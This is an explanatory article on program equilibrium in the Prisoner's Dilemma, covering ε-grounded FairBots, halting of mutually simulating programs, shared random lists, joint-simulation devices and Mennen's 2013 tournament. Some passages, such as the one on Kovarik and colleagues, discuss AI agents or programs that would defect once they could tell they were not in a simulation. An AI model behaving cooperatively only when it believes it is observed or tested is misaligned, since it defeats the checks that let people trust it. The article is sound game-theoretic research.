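| 2/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

In some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, no value of ε gives an equilibrium. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 7 instead of 4, Player 2 could gain by defecting a quarter of the time. Even with ε close to zero, Player 1's program would also defect about a quarter of the time, but usually not in the same games. Player 2 would get 7 in about 19% of games, 3 in 56%, 1 in 6% and 0 in the rest, for an average of about 3.06. The equilibrium fails because taking turns exploiting each other has a higher average payoff (3.5) than mutual cooperation (3).

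### Opponents that loop

The halting proof assumes that the opponent either halts or sometimes stops simulating. If the opponent always loops, the ε-grounded FairBot halts only when it cooperates immediately. With ε = 0.1, it halts in one game out of ten on average, and a smaller ε makes halting less likely.

Oesterheld's 2018 paper follows Tennenholtz in restricting the players' programs to prevent non-halting. Tennenholtz's condition would be too strict, because it requires a program to halt whatever the opponent submits. A suitable set could contain every ε-grounded FairBot with ε above zero and every program that halts on all inputs. Any two programs in this set halt against each other with probability 1, so it is a weaker version of what Duclaux and colleagues call a mutually halting set, in which halting is certain.

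Player 2 might still gain by sometimes looping, depending on the non-halting rule. The following calculation is based on the payoff table and is not a published result. Suppose Player 2's program cooperates with probability c, defects with probability r and loops with probability ℓ. Player 1's ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, defects with probability (1 − ε)r and loops with probability (1 − ε)ℓ.

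If looping counts as defecting, the earlier formula applies with r + ℓ in place of r. If looping counts as cooperating, the formula applies unchanged. Cooper and colleagues' rule excludes any program with ℓ above zero from the comparison. In all three cases, Player 2 gains nothing by deviating if ε is at most 2/3.

Fortnow's payoffs need a separate calculation. He doesn't allow random numbers inside programs, so the calculation uses only his payoffs for looping and ignores the discount for running time. Let s = c + r be the probability that Player 2's program halts.

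1. Player 2 gets 0 when its program loops. When the program halts, Player 2 gets 3 points unless Player 1 defects, because a looping Player 1 counts as having done whatever suits Player 2 best. Defecting adds 1 point.
2. The average is 3s(1 − (1 − ε)r) + r.
3. For any fixed s, this changes at a constant rate as r grows, so the best choice is either never to defect or to defect whenever the program halts.
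4. If Player 2 never defects, the payoff is 3s, which is at most 3.
5. If Player 2 defects whenever the program halts, the payoff is 4s − 3(1 − ε)s². This never exceeds 3 if ε is at most 2/3.

Looping helps a player who won't cooperate. With ε = 0.1, always defecting earns 1.3, while defecting 74% of the time and looping otherwise earns about 1.48, which is still half of what cooperating earns. The gain comes from games in which Player 1's program gets stuck simulating a run of Player 2's program that loops, while Player 2's actual run defects and earns 4.

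The table shows the results for ε = 0.1:

| Rule | Payoff to an opponent who always loops | Payoff to the FairBot's owner against that opponent | Best payoff to an opponent who only defects or loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping pays 0 (Fortnow) | 0 | 0.3 | 1.48 |
| Looping counts as defecting | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Looping counts as cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Non-halting pairs have no payoffs (Cooper and colleagues) | Undefined | Undefined | 1.3 |

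No opponent can get more than 3, so the ε-grounded FairBot passes the exploitation test under all four rules. Under Fortnow's rule, this result depends on his assumption that the base game has no negative payoffs.

Under Fortnow's rule, an opponent who always loops can still push the FairBot's owner down to 0.3, below the minimax payoff of 1, though the opponent gets nothing. An identity checker, which doesn't run its opponent, would defect against this one and earn its owner 4.

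The looping threat described earlier doesn't gain anything either. It runs its opponent, defects if the result is cooperation, and otherwise loops. An ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates immediately in only 10% of the threat's simulations. In the rest, FairBot runs the threat program, which never cooperates, so FairBot doesn't cooperate. The threat therefore defects 10% of the time and loops 90% of the time. Its owner averages about 0.37 under Fortnow's payoffs, 1.3 if looping counts as defecting, and 2.83 if it counts as cooperating.

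### Meeting programs of other kinds

The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that search for proofs, as Oesterheld's 2022 note shows.

Let A be the statement that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If A has a proof, the proof-based FairBot finds it and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, since it either cooperates immediately or copies its opponent. The axioms can therefore prove that if A has a proof, A is true. By Löb's theorem, they then prove A.

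CIMCIC, a program by Critch and colleagues, doesn't need the theorem. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, which is easy to prove when the opponent copies its move.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against such a program only with probability 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it. With ε = 0.1, PrudentBot's owner gets 1.3 and the other player gets 0.9, when both could have had 3. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot to require only a proof that the probability of defection against such a program is at least some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the two programs cooperate.

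The identity checker remains incompatible. It defects, and the ε-grounded FairBot nearly always defects in return.

Against a program that always cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and earns 3, although defecting would earn 4. Filan finds this "pretty sad", particularly since people do submit badly designed programs to tournaments. Oesterheld answers that an opponent who seems to cooperate unconditionally may be part of a more careful plan. A player could write a list of programs and submit one of them at random:

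- Program 1 always cooperates.
- Program 2 runs the opponent against Program 1 and copies the result.
- Program 3 runs the opponent against Program 2 and copies the result, and so on down the list.

An opponent who defects against Program 1 gains 1 point if the player submitted Program 1 but loses 3 points if the player submitted Program 2. If each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it, defecting raises the opponent's expected score only if 1 > 3(1 − ε). This requires ε to be greater than 2/3, the same limit as before.

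With the list, the player makes the random choice instead of the running program. If both players use such lists, each simulation involves an earlier program from one of the lists, until Program 1 cooperates, so the programs are certain to halt against each other whichever ones the players drew. But every program after the first can still get stuck against a program that loops.

### Tit for tat inside a single game

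Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, the innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, and each run that copies a result corresponds to a later round. The program's final output is its move in the last round.

The matching repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, so it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. Cooper and colleagues point out that the players in such a game don't know which round is last. A simulated program likewise can't detect that it is being simulated.

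The average payoffs per round also match those in the program game. With ε = 0.1, the repeated game lasts ten rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 13, or 1.3 per round. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 9, or 0.9 per round.

The idea is older than both Oesterheld's paper and NicerBot, the version that uses a reflective oracle. In a 2013 forum thread about a tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, one participant described a MimicBot, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise returns the result of simulating its opponent. The participant gave the average depth of simulation as 1/ε and stated that cooperating was the best reply if ε was below 1/2. That limit is correct for payoffs of 3,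 2, 1 and 0, rather than the 4, 3, 1 and 0 used here.

### Turning other strategies into programs

Oesterheld's general version, called the ε-grounded πBot, replaces tit for tat with another strategy, π:

```
with probability ε:
    play the strategy's opening move
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program with this program as its input
    play the strategy's reply to the action that comes out
```

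He proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy. For example, the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy is in the repeated game, where exploitability is how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the program or strategy.

The replies can be more forgiving than tit for tat. Suppose a program cooperates after 30% of the defections it sees in simulation. With ε = 0.1, it still defects 63% of the time against an opponent that always defects. That opponent gets 1 point for defecting, plus 3 points the 37% of the time that the program cooperates. This averages 2.11 points, so cooperating is still better.

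In games with more than two actions, a program can also lead its opponent towards cooperation gradually. For example, if each player contributes between $0 and $10 to a joint project, a program can use a cautious strategy that opens with $0 and then contributes $1 more than the other player did, up to $10. When two such programs play each other, the innermost run contributes $0, the run that started it contributes $1, and so on. With ε = 0.01, about 90% of chains have at least ten simulations, which is enough for the player to contribute the full $10.

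The method works only for strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. It can't handle win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches otherwise, because the program has no access to its own previous move. Nor can it handle grim trigger, in which a player defects forever after a single defection, because that requires the whole history. A program could find the missing moves by running more simulations, but if each run starts two or more others, the runs can multiply faster than they end.

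The program receives only one move as input, which also limits the agreements it can enforce, even between two players. Cooper and colleagues show this with a milder version of the earlier game. Player 1 either keeps $3 or sends it to Player 2, who receives $6. Player 2 now returns $2 if greedy and $4 if charitable. If Player 1 always sends the money and Player 2 is greedy half the time, each gets $3 on average.

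No pair of ε-grounded πBots can sustain an agreement in which Player 1 always sends and Player 2 randomises. Player 1's program observes only one simulated action, which may be greedy even when Player 2 is following the agreement. If the program sometimes keeps the money after a greedy action, it will sometimes do so when Player 2 has kept to the agreement. If it never does, Player 2 gains by being greedy every time. To detect this, Player 1's program would have to observe enough of Player 2's moves to estimate how often Player 2 is greedy.

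## Simulating several opponents without endless branching

In a three-player game, a program that cooperates only if both opponents do has to run two simulations. The single chain of runs that lets the ε-grounded FairBot halt then becomes a branching tree, which may never end.

### Two simulations per run

Suppose each of three players submits this program:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
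    run both opponents' programs
    cooperate if both cooperate, and defect if not
```

Each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. With ε = 0.1, that makes 1.8 simulations at the first level, 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth.

Some of these trees of simulations still end by luck. Cooper and colleagues work out how often, using f(t) for the probability that a run ends with at most t levels of simulations below it:

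1. A run with no simulations below it must have cooperated immediately, so f(0) = ε.
2. A run ends within t levels if it cooperates immediately, or if it starts two simulations and both end within t − 1 levels. This gives f(t) = ε + (1 − ε)f(t − 1)².
3. With ε = 0.1, the values are 0.1, 0.109, 0.1107, 0.1110 and so on. They rise towards a limit x, which must satisfy x = ε + (1 − ε)x².
4. This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). If ε is below 1/2, the values start below ε/(1 − ε) and can never pass it, so ε/(1 − ε) is the limit.

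With ε = 0.1, a program therefore halts with probability 1/9, or about 11%. The three submitted programs draw separate random numbers, so all three halt in an average of only one game in 729.

| ε | One program halts | All three halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.14% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

A small ε only slows the programs in the two-player game, but here it makes them unlikely to halt at all. Raising ε to 1/2 solves this, but the programs then cooperate half the time without checking anything, and the average number of runs is still infinite. With ε = 0.6 the average falls to five runs, but as Filan says of values above a half, "you're not really simulating much". The minimum ε rises with the number of opponents, and a program that simulates ten needs an ε of at least 0.9.

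The same equation gives the chance that a family name dies out if each bearer has either two children who pass it on or none. Whenever the average number of such children is above 1, the name has some chance of continuing forever. Cooper and colleagues prove the corresponding result for simulations, no matter how a program chooses the number to run.

### Two players are enough

Branching can also happen with only two players. If each program runs its opponent twice, the equation is the same, and each program halts 11% of the time when ε = 0.1.

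It is enough for one of them to do so. Suppose Player 1 submits an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot. Player 2's program also cooperates with probability ε, but otherwise runs Player 1's program twice and cooperates only if both runs cooperate. Let x be the probability that Player 1's program halts, and y the probability that Player 2's does:

- x = ε + (1 − ε)y
- y = ε + (1 − ε)x²

With ε = 0.1, x is about 23% and y about 15%, so both programs halt in only 3.5% of games. Player 1's program starts at most one simulation, but the program it simulates starts two.

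The players' payoffs depend on the non-halting rule. The figures here are calculated from the payoff table, not taken from published results. Every run that ends returns cooperation, so if looping counts as cooperating, both players still get 3. If looping counts as defecting, Player 1 averages about 1.21 and Player 2 about 1.55. Fortnow's payoffs would give them about 0.70 and 0.45. Under Cooper and colleagues' definition, the pair has no payoffs.

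### Simulating one opponent at random

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions a simple remedy, which is to simulate only one opponent, picked at random. Each run then starts at most one other run, and the programs halt for the same reason as in the two-player game.

Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who cooperates adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, while a player who defects adds 2 to their own payoff only. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, and a lone defector gets 4.

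Suppose Player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q, while the other two copy an opponent chosen at random:

1. Let p be the probability that Player 2 defects. By symmetry, it is the same for Player 3.
2. Player 2's program simulates Player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2 and Player 3's with probability (1 − ε)/2. Therefore p = (1 − ε)q/2 + (1 − ε)p/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).
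3. Player 1 gains 1 point from each defection and loses 1 point whenever another player defects. The average change is q − 2p.
4. This is zero or less if ε is at most 1/3, so the three programs are then an equilibrium.

With ε = 0.1, a player who always defects averages about 2.36 instead of 3.

The players can also form a ring, in which each program simulates the next player's program and the last simulates the first. By the same kind of calculation, this is an equilibrium for any ε above zero up to about 0.38. Both schemes work because a defection leads to punishment for everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

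### When the punisher has to know who defected first

In another game from Cooper and colleagues, this information is essential:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing.
- Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 points from one of the other two and give them to the other.

If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6 points. Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting. Player 3 can punish this by defecting too, which lowers Player 2's score by 3, and Player 1 can lower it by another 3. Both punishments are needed to outweigh the gain, since together they remove 6 points.

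Suppose Player 1's program simulates one of the other players at random and takes points from that player if that player defects. Suppose also that ε is close to zero and Player 2 always defects. Player 3's program simulates Player 2's and defects as a punishment, so Player 1's program sees a defection whichever player it simulates. Half the time it simulates Player 2 and takes 3 points from that player. The other half it simulates Player 3 and gives 3 points to Player 2. These cancel out on average, so Player 2 loses only the 3 points from Player 3's defection and comes out 2 points ahead.

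To deter Player 2, Player 1's program would have to simulate Player 2 more often than Player 3, with a probability higher by at least 2/3. It can't also deter Player 3, because that requires simulating Player 3 more often than Player 2. Cooper and colleagues check Player 1's other possible responses, such as punishing the player who was not simulated, and none works either.

Player 1 needs to observe both players, and also what each of them was responding to.

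### Passing on a shortened list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make this possible by changing how programs get their random numbers. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and uses the list for all its random choices. Given the same list and the same opponents, it always does the same thing. A program that runs another program can choose which list to give it.

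The new ε-grounded program works as follows:

```
count the numbers before the first one below ε, and call the count T
for k = T, T − 1, ..., 1:
    run every player's program, including this one,
        on the list without its first k numbers
    record their actions
play the strategy's reply to all the recorded actions
```

If T is zero, the program runs no simulations and plays its opening move. Otherwise, the simulations act as the earlier rounds of a repeated game. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the list starts 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, the first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so T is 3.

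| Numbers removed | List starts with | T for that run | Round of the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04, 0.57 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.81 | 2 | 3 |
| None (the actual game) | 0.62, 0.35 | 3 | 4 |

In round 1, every program finds a number below 0.1 at the start of its list and plays its opening move. In round 2, every program simulates round 1 and replies to it. However many branches there are, they all end at the same number, 0.04. A shortened list looks like any other random list, so a program can't use the list to detect that it is being simulated.

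The program has access to everyone's actions in every earlier round, including its own. It can therefore use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, which the original ε-grounded πBot cannot.

It also solves the problem of the first defector. Player 1's program looks for the earliest defection on record and takes points from that player, while Players 2 and 3 defect after any defection. Even if each program has its own list, each of the other players detects a defection with probability at least (1 − ε) times the probability that it happens. A player who defects gains 5 points and loses at least 6(1 − ε), which is a net loss if ε is below 1/6.

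The longer record also helps in the two-player game where Player 1 sends money and Player 2 is meant to be greedy half the time. Player 2's program can be greedy in even-numbered rounds and charitable in odd-numbered ones, and the actual game is almost equally likely to be in either kind of round. With ε = 0.01, Player 2 is greedy 49.7% of the time, and Player 1 averages slightly more than the $3 it would get by keeping the money. Player 1's program can check each earlier round against the schedule and keep the money if Player 2's program has ever departed from it. Cooper and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with roughly this mixture exists.

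### Why the simulations end

Each simulation removes at least one number from the list and never goes past the first number below ε. T, the count of numbers before that one, therefore falls at every level, so the tree of simulations is at most T levels deep. T is finite with probability 1, since the probability that it is at least k is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.1, T averages nine.

Players don't all have to choose the same ε. If one uses 0.1 and another 0.2, the number 0.15 stops only the program with 0.2, but a number below 0.1 stops both. The argument therefore still works if T is counted for the smallest ε. Cooper and colleagues use it to prove that any number of these programs almost surely halt against each other if every ε is above zero and every strategy is computable. They assume that comparing a number with ε takes no time, although a number with infinitely many digits could take arbitrarily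 long to compare.

They also prove that the programs halt if one player submits a different kind of program that meets five conditions:

- It never runs itself against the other submitted programs.
- When it runs another player's program against the submitted ones, it passes on its own list with at most c numbers removed from the start, for some fixed c.
- It starts only finitely many such simulations directly.
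- It halts if all of those simulations halt.
- It never passes on a list that had no chance of coming up at random.

These simulations may use the full list, so a plain copier qualifies. The program is not allowed to run itself, because it could then do so on the same list forever.

An outside program that removes several numbers at once could skip the one that would have stopped the others. The proof therefore requires c + 1 consecutive numbers below ε, which is too many for the program to skip. If c is 2 and ε is 0.1, this takes about 1,100 numbers on average, so the guarantee allows for very deep simulations.

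A program that loops on purpose fails the fourth condition. Against an opponent that always loops, the new program halts only if T is zero, which happens with probability ε. The new program is therefore as vulnerable to looping opponents as the original FairBot.

### Running time with and without stored results

The programs halt, but they repeat a lot of work. With three players, a run with T = 1 starts three simulations, for four runs in total. A run with T = 2 starts three simulations with T = 1 and three with T = 0, for a total of 1 + 12 + 3 = 16 runs. Each increase of one in T multiplies the total by four, so T = 9 requires 262,144 runs.

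With ε = 0.1, each additional number makes a list of that length 0.9 times as likely. This drop is far too small to offset a fourfold increase in work, so the average running time is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that it is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. Every program in round 5 simulates rounds 1 to 4 on the same shortened lists, and so does every program in round 6. If the computer stores each result the first time and looks it up afterwards, it needs only one simulation per player per round. With three players and T = 9, that is 27 simulations. The store has to cover simulations that other programs start, because those include most of the duplicates.

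With stored results, the average running time is finite and grows at most as a power of 1/ε, provided the strategy itself runs in polynomial time. For example, if a strategy's reply takes time proportional to the length of the record, the average running time grows no faster than 1/ε², so making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by at most about 100.

### Shared and private lists

The programs halt whether all players receive the same list or each receives a private one, but the simulations are less informative with private lists. If the list is shared, all the programs simulate the same earlier rounds and get the same results. With private lists, each program simulates a different history, so one may simulate a defection by Player 3 and punish it while another simulates a history in which everyone cooperated.

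Player 3 can exploit this by basing its defections on the number just after the first one below ε. This number stays the same however the other programs shorten a given list, so for each list, Player 3 either always defects or never does. If Player 3 defects on one list in ten, Players 1 and 2 each detect it in at most one game in ten, and usually in different games. If only a joint punishment works, they apply it in at most one game in a hundred.

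With a shared list, these programs can reach in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. With private lists, they can still reach any such payoffs that don't require coordination if each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. In some other games, even a more general class of simulating programs cannot reach all of these payoffs if the programs halt and output independently.

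The version with a shared list also gives each program some private random numbers. A program that acts on these would be unpredictable again, so the others treat its action as hidden and can punish it. No procedure can decide in general whether an action depends on the private numbers, so they check only whether the program reads them. Filan thinks players would find it hard to coordinate on this punishment, because a player might naively regard private random numbers as their own business. Oesterheld agrees that some games may call for private choices, such as choosing a password, which the others could predict if it came from the shared list. He suggests that programs might punish private choices only in games where they do harm.

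Filan also worries that players would have to agree on which public source of random numbers to use. If they use different sources, the programs still halt, but the players are in the same situation as with private lists.

Players can also create a shared list themselves, much as Fortnow's players did to choose between two cafés. Each player writes a random string of bits into their program, and the programs combine the strings into a seed that generates the list. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so there is a highest possible T. A program that could detect it had reached this maximum could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that finding the maximum would take too much computation if the seeds were long, but leave this for future work.

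### Devices that stop every simulation together

The players can also use a shared device to determine when their programs stop simulating each other. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses one for games in which players have private information. For instance, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm its military strength, but the inspection would also reveal a weak point. The country wants to allow the inspection only if the other country's program will respond peacefully.

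The device tracks which run started which, and draws one random number for each level of simulation. Every program at a level sees that level's number and the next one. The simulations stop when two numbers in a row are below ε. Two are needed because the programs have to settle both what to disclose and how to act. With ε = 0.1, this takes about 110 levels on average. The device doesn't tell programs which level they are on, since a program that knew it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game.

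The result is an approximate equilibrium, in which a player may still gain by deviating, up to about 2% of the game's highest payoff with ε = 0.01 and 23% with ε = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues point out that the programs in this model also reveal the exact probabilities of their actions. One simulation of each opponent is then enough to check whether it is following the agreement. Cooper and colleagues' own programs get only one action from each run, so they need a longer record.

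Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, use a device that simulates all the players together. Two AI agents watch a simulation of themselves playing the game before choosing their actions. This would not help if the simulated agents had no device of their own, because agents who had watched a simulation would then know they were in the actual game and would defect.

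The simulated agents therefore watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, there is a small probability, such as 1%, that the device stops instead of running another simulation. The agents at that level then have to act immediately, and the results pass back up to the actual game. Each level has only one joint simulation, so the simulations form a single chain regardless of the number of players. With a 1% chance of stopping at each level, the chain averages 99 simulations.

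An agent that has watched a simulation could still be in one itself. Suppose both agents use grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and let ρ be the probability of refusal. An agent that defects is in the actual game with probability ρ, and then it gains 1 point. With probability 1 − ρ it is in a simulation, so the agents at every level above defect as well, and its payoff in the actual game falls from 3 to 1. Defecting therefore has no expected benefit if ρ ≤ 2(1 − ρ), which means ρ ≤ 2/3. The same limit applies to ε in the two-player FairBot.

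Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a repeated game, which gives a folk theorem for any number of players. Some of the equilibria are unfair. For example, whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, one agent could insist on defecting while the other cooperates. With a 1% chance of refusal, the first agent's average payoff would be about 3.1 and the second's about 2.7. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with a shared list as roughly a version of this device that needs no central machine.

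Because the device controls when the chain stops, an agent can't make it longer by requesting more simulations. But the device can show a level's result to the level above only after the agents at that level have acted, so an agent that never chooses an action holds up every level above it, including the actual game.

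## Time limits in tournaments and in code written by language models

An organiser who runs actual programs can set a time limit and treat any program that exceeds it as having failed. The organiser can apply this rule without solving the halting problem, because checking whether a program has finished within, say, ten seconds only requires a clock. But the rule also fails programs that would have finished a little later. Programs that simulate their opponents are particularly at risk, because their running time depends on their opponents' running time.

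### Alex Mennen's 2013 tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for users of the internet forum LessWrong. Each person could enter one program, written in Scheme, a language in which programs can easily run other programs' code. Every program played each of the others once. In each game, it received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D".

Mennen treated anything else as a third result, "other". This covered timeouts, crashes and wrong outputs such as the full word "Cooperate". The payoffs were as follows:

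| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Player 1: other | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player whose program timed out got the payoff for cooperating, and the opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. Mennen wanted nobody to have a reason to let their own program fail or to trick another program into failing. A timeout always earns 1 point less than defecting would have, and a player gets no more from an opponent's timeout than from its defection.

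The looping threat described earlier fails under this rule because a player who defects against it still gets 1. Two plain copiers get 0 each, one point less than each of two programs that always defect would get.

One participant objected that players in a tournament care about their rank. If a player defects and a rival times out, the player gets 1, the same as if the rival had defected, but the rival gets 0 instead of 1. Mennen agreed but expected the effect to be small in a tournament with many entries. He also thought that a program attentive enough to be tricked into timing out was probably looking for a way to cooperate, so tricking it would waste a chance to earn more. The reply was that the gains could add up if many of the games would have ended in mutual defection anyway.

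Another participant suggested counting everything except cooperation as defection, but Mennen kept his three-way table. Under the suggested rule, a program that timed out against a defector would have scored 1 point, and its rival would not have gained in rank.

### Random programs win

The tournament had 21 entries, so each program played 20 games. As Mennen reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. Sy's program defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time.

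Luck played a large part. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28, although they did exactly the same thing. Sy's program happened to defect in 19 of its 20 games. A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times to average out such differences:

| Entry | What it did | Tournament score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with programs that always cooperate; otherwise waited 9 seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
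| selbram | In effect, always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |

Defecting scored well because many opponents did not punish it. A program that always defects gets 1 point from every game and 2 more whenever its opponent cooperates, so selbram's mean score implies that about eight of the 20 opponents cooperated. A participant examined the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a simple defector.

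Some of these programs relied on crude text checks. The entry that came last cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine". It also cooperated with programs that contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread", including the simplest program that always defects. Another entry crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran code, because its author had set up the simulation incorrectly.

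### Quinn's nine-second delay

Quinn's program paused for nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it once had a second left to act, but an opponent that simulated it twice needed 18 seconds and timed out. Quinn expected any program that ran two simulations to defect anyway, so the delay would take a point from the opponent without lowering Quinn's score.

The high mean in the reruns does not show that this tactic worked. When a simulator times out, Quinn gets 1 point, the same as if the simulator had defected. The delay could raise Quinn's score only if an opponent used a timer and cooperated with programs that took too long. Several entries had timers, but participants described them as a way to stop and defect.

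The delay may even have lowered Quinn's score. HonoreDB's program timed out against Quinn's but cooperated with selbram's, which always defected. If it would also have cooperated with a faster version of Quinn's program, Quinn would have got 3 points instead of 1.

The comparison with selbram's program suggests another explanation for the high score of Quinn's program, which is that more opponents cooperated with it. Quinn's program cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate, so it got 2 points from each, while selbram's got 3. Quinn's still finished 0.93 points ahead because about seven of its other 17 opponents cooperated with it, compared with about five for selbram's. These figures are calculated from the scores and assume that both programs acted in the reruns as they had in the tournament.

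Those two extra opponents may have tested how a program treats one that always cooperates. Mennen's announcement included a sample entry that did this, and Quinn's program would have passed the test. Nobody measured the pause's effect directly by rerunning the tournament without it.

Another participant described a "Hawkbot" that would wait 9.999 seconds before defecting, and expected it to do very well against simulators. Others pointed out that it would get at most 1 point whenever an opponent timed out. Whether such a program does better than an ordinary defector depends on the payoffs for a timeout:

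| Rule for the program that times out | Slow defector gets | Simulator's owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mennen's payoffs | 1 | 0 |
| Counts as defecting | 1 | 1 |
| Counts as cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Gets 0, and the opponent gets the best payoff for their action (Fortnow) | 3 | 0 |

These calculations use Mennen's payoffs for cooperating and defecting and ignore Fortnow's discount for running time. Under the last two rules, a player has a strong reason to make simulators time out. Under Mennen's rule, the only benefit of doing so is a better rank, and counting a timeout as defection removes that benefit too.

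Filan took part in a later tournament, run on the prediction-market site Manifold, in which programs that ran too long were disqualified. If the time spent running an opponent's code counted towards the limit, a single slow opponent could eliminate a simulator from the whole tournament, a harsher penalty than losing one game. The programs also had to be short, and Filan found that simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing.

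### How a time limit affects the ε-grounded FairBot

A time limit can stop two ε-grounded FairBots from cooperating if ε is small, because time may run out before any run in the chain of simulations cooperates without simulating its opponent. Without a limit, a small ε only makes them slower.

If each run takes a tenth of a second, a ten-second limit allows 100 nested runs. By the earlier run-length formula, a chain needs more than 100 runs with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.6% if ε is 0.05 and 37% if ε is 0.01. A game has two chains, one for each player's program, so the chance that at least one runs out of time is about 1.2% if ε is 0.05 and 60% if ε is 0.01.

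Under Mennen's payoffs, a timeout hurts only the other player. If Player 1's program times out and Player 2's cooperates, Player 1 still gets 2 points and Player 2 gets none. Each player's average is therefore 2 points times the probability that the other player's program finishes:

| ε | A chain runs out of time | At least one of the two does | Average payoff against a copy | Payoff to an opponent who always defects |
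|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 60% | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 13% | 25% | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.005% | 2.00 | 1.20 |

With this limit, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 makes the programs much better at cooperating with each other and gives a defector only 0.08 points more. The best ε depends on how many runs fit within the limit. If each run took a millisecond, 10,000 would fit, and even an ε of 0.01 would almost never cause a timeout. A program that needs several seconds to analyse its opponent before each simulation could fit in only a few runs and would need a much larger ε.

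The time limit also doesn't help an ε-grounded FairBot whose opponent loops. FairBot keeps simulating the opponent until its own time runs out, so the organiser stops it before it can defect.

### BudgetBot

A program can avoid this by setting a shorter limit on its own simulations. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives an example called BudgetBot:

```
run the opponent's program with this program as its input,
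    for at most one second
if it finishes:
    play whatever action comes out
else:
    defect
```

BudgetBot is a plain copier with a one-second timer, so it halts against every opponent, including one that loops. When it plays a copy of itself, each run starts another run with a new timer. Without the timers, this regress would never end. The outermost timer started first, so it expires first, and both programs defect.

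If BudgetBot cooperated on a timeout, two copies would cooperate with each other. But a program that waited two seconds and then defected could exploit BudgetBot. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, that program would get 4 and BudgetBot's owner would get 0.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* uses BudgetBot to show a weakness in a program that inspects its opponent's code without running it. The inspector replaces each simulation of itself in the opponent's code with the answer "cooperate", then cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect.

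BudgetBot passes this inspection because the edit removed the slow simulation that decides BudgetBot's action, so the timer can't expire. In the actual game, BudgetBot runs the inspector. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects while the inspector still cooperates, so the inspector's owner gets 0.

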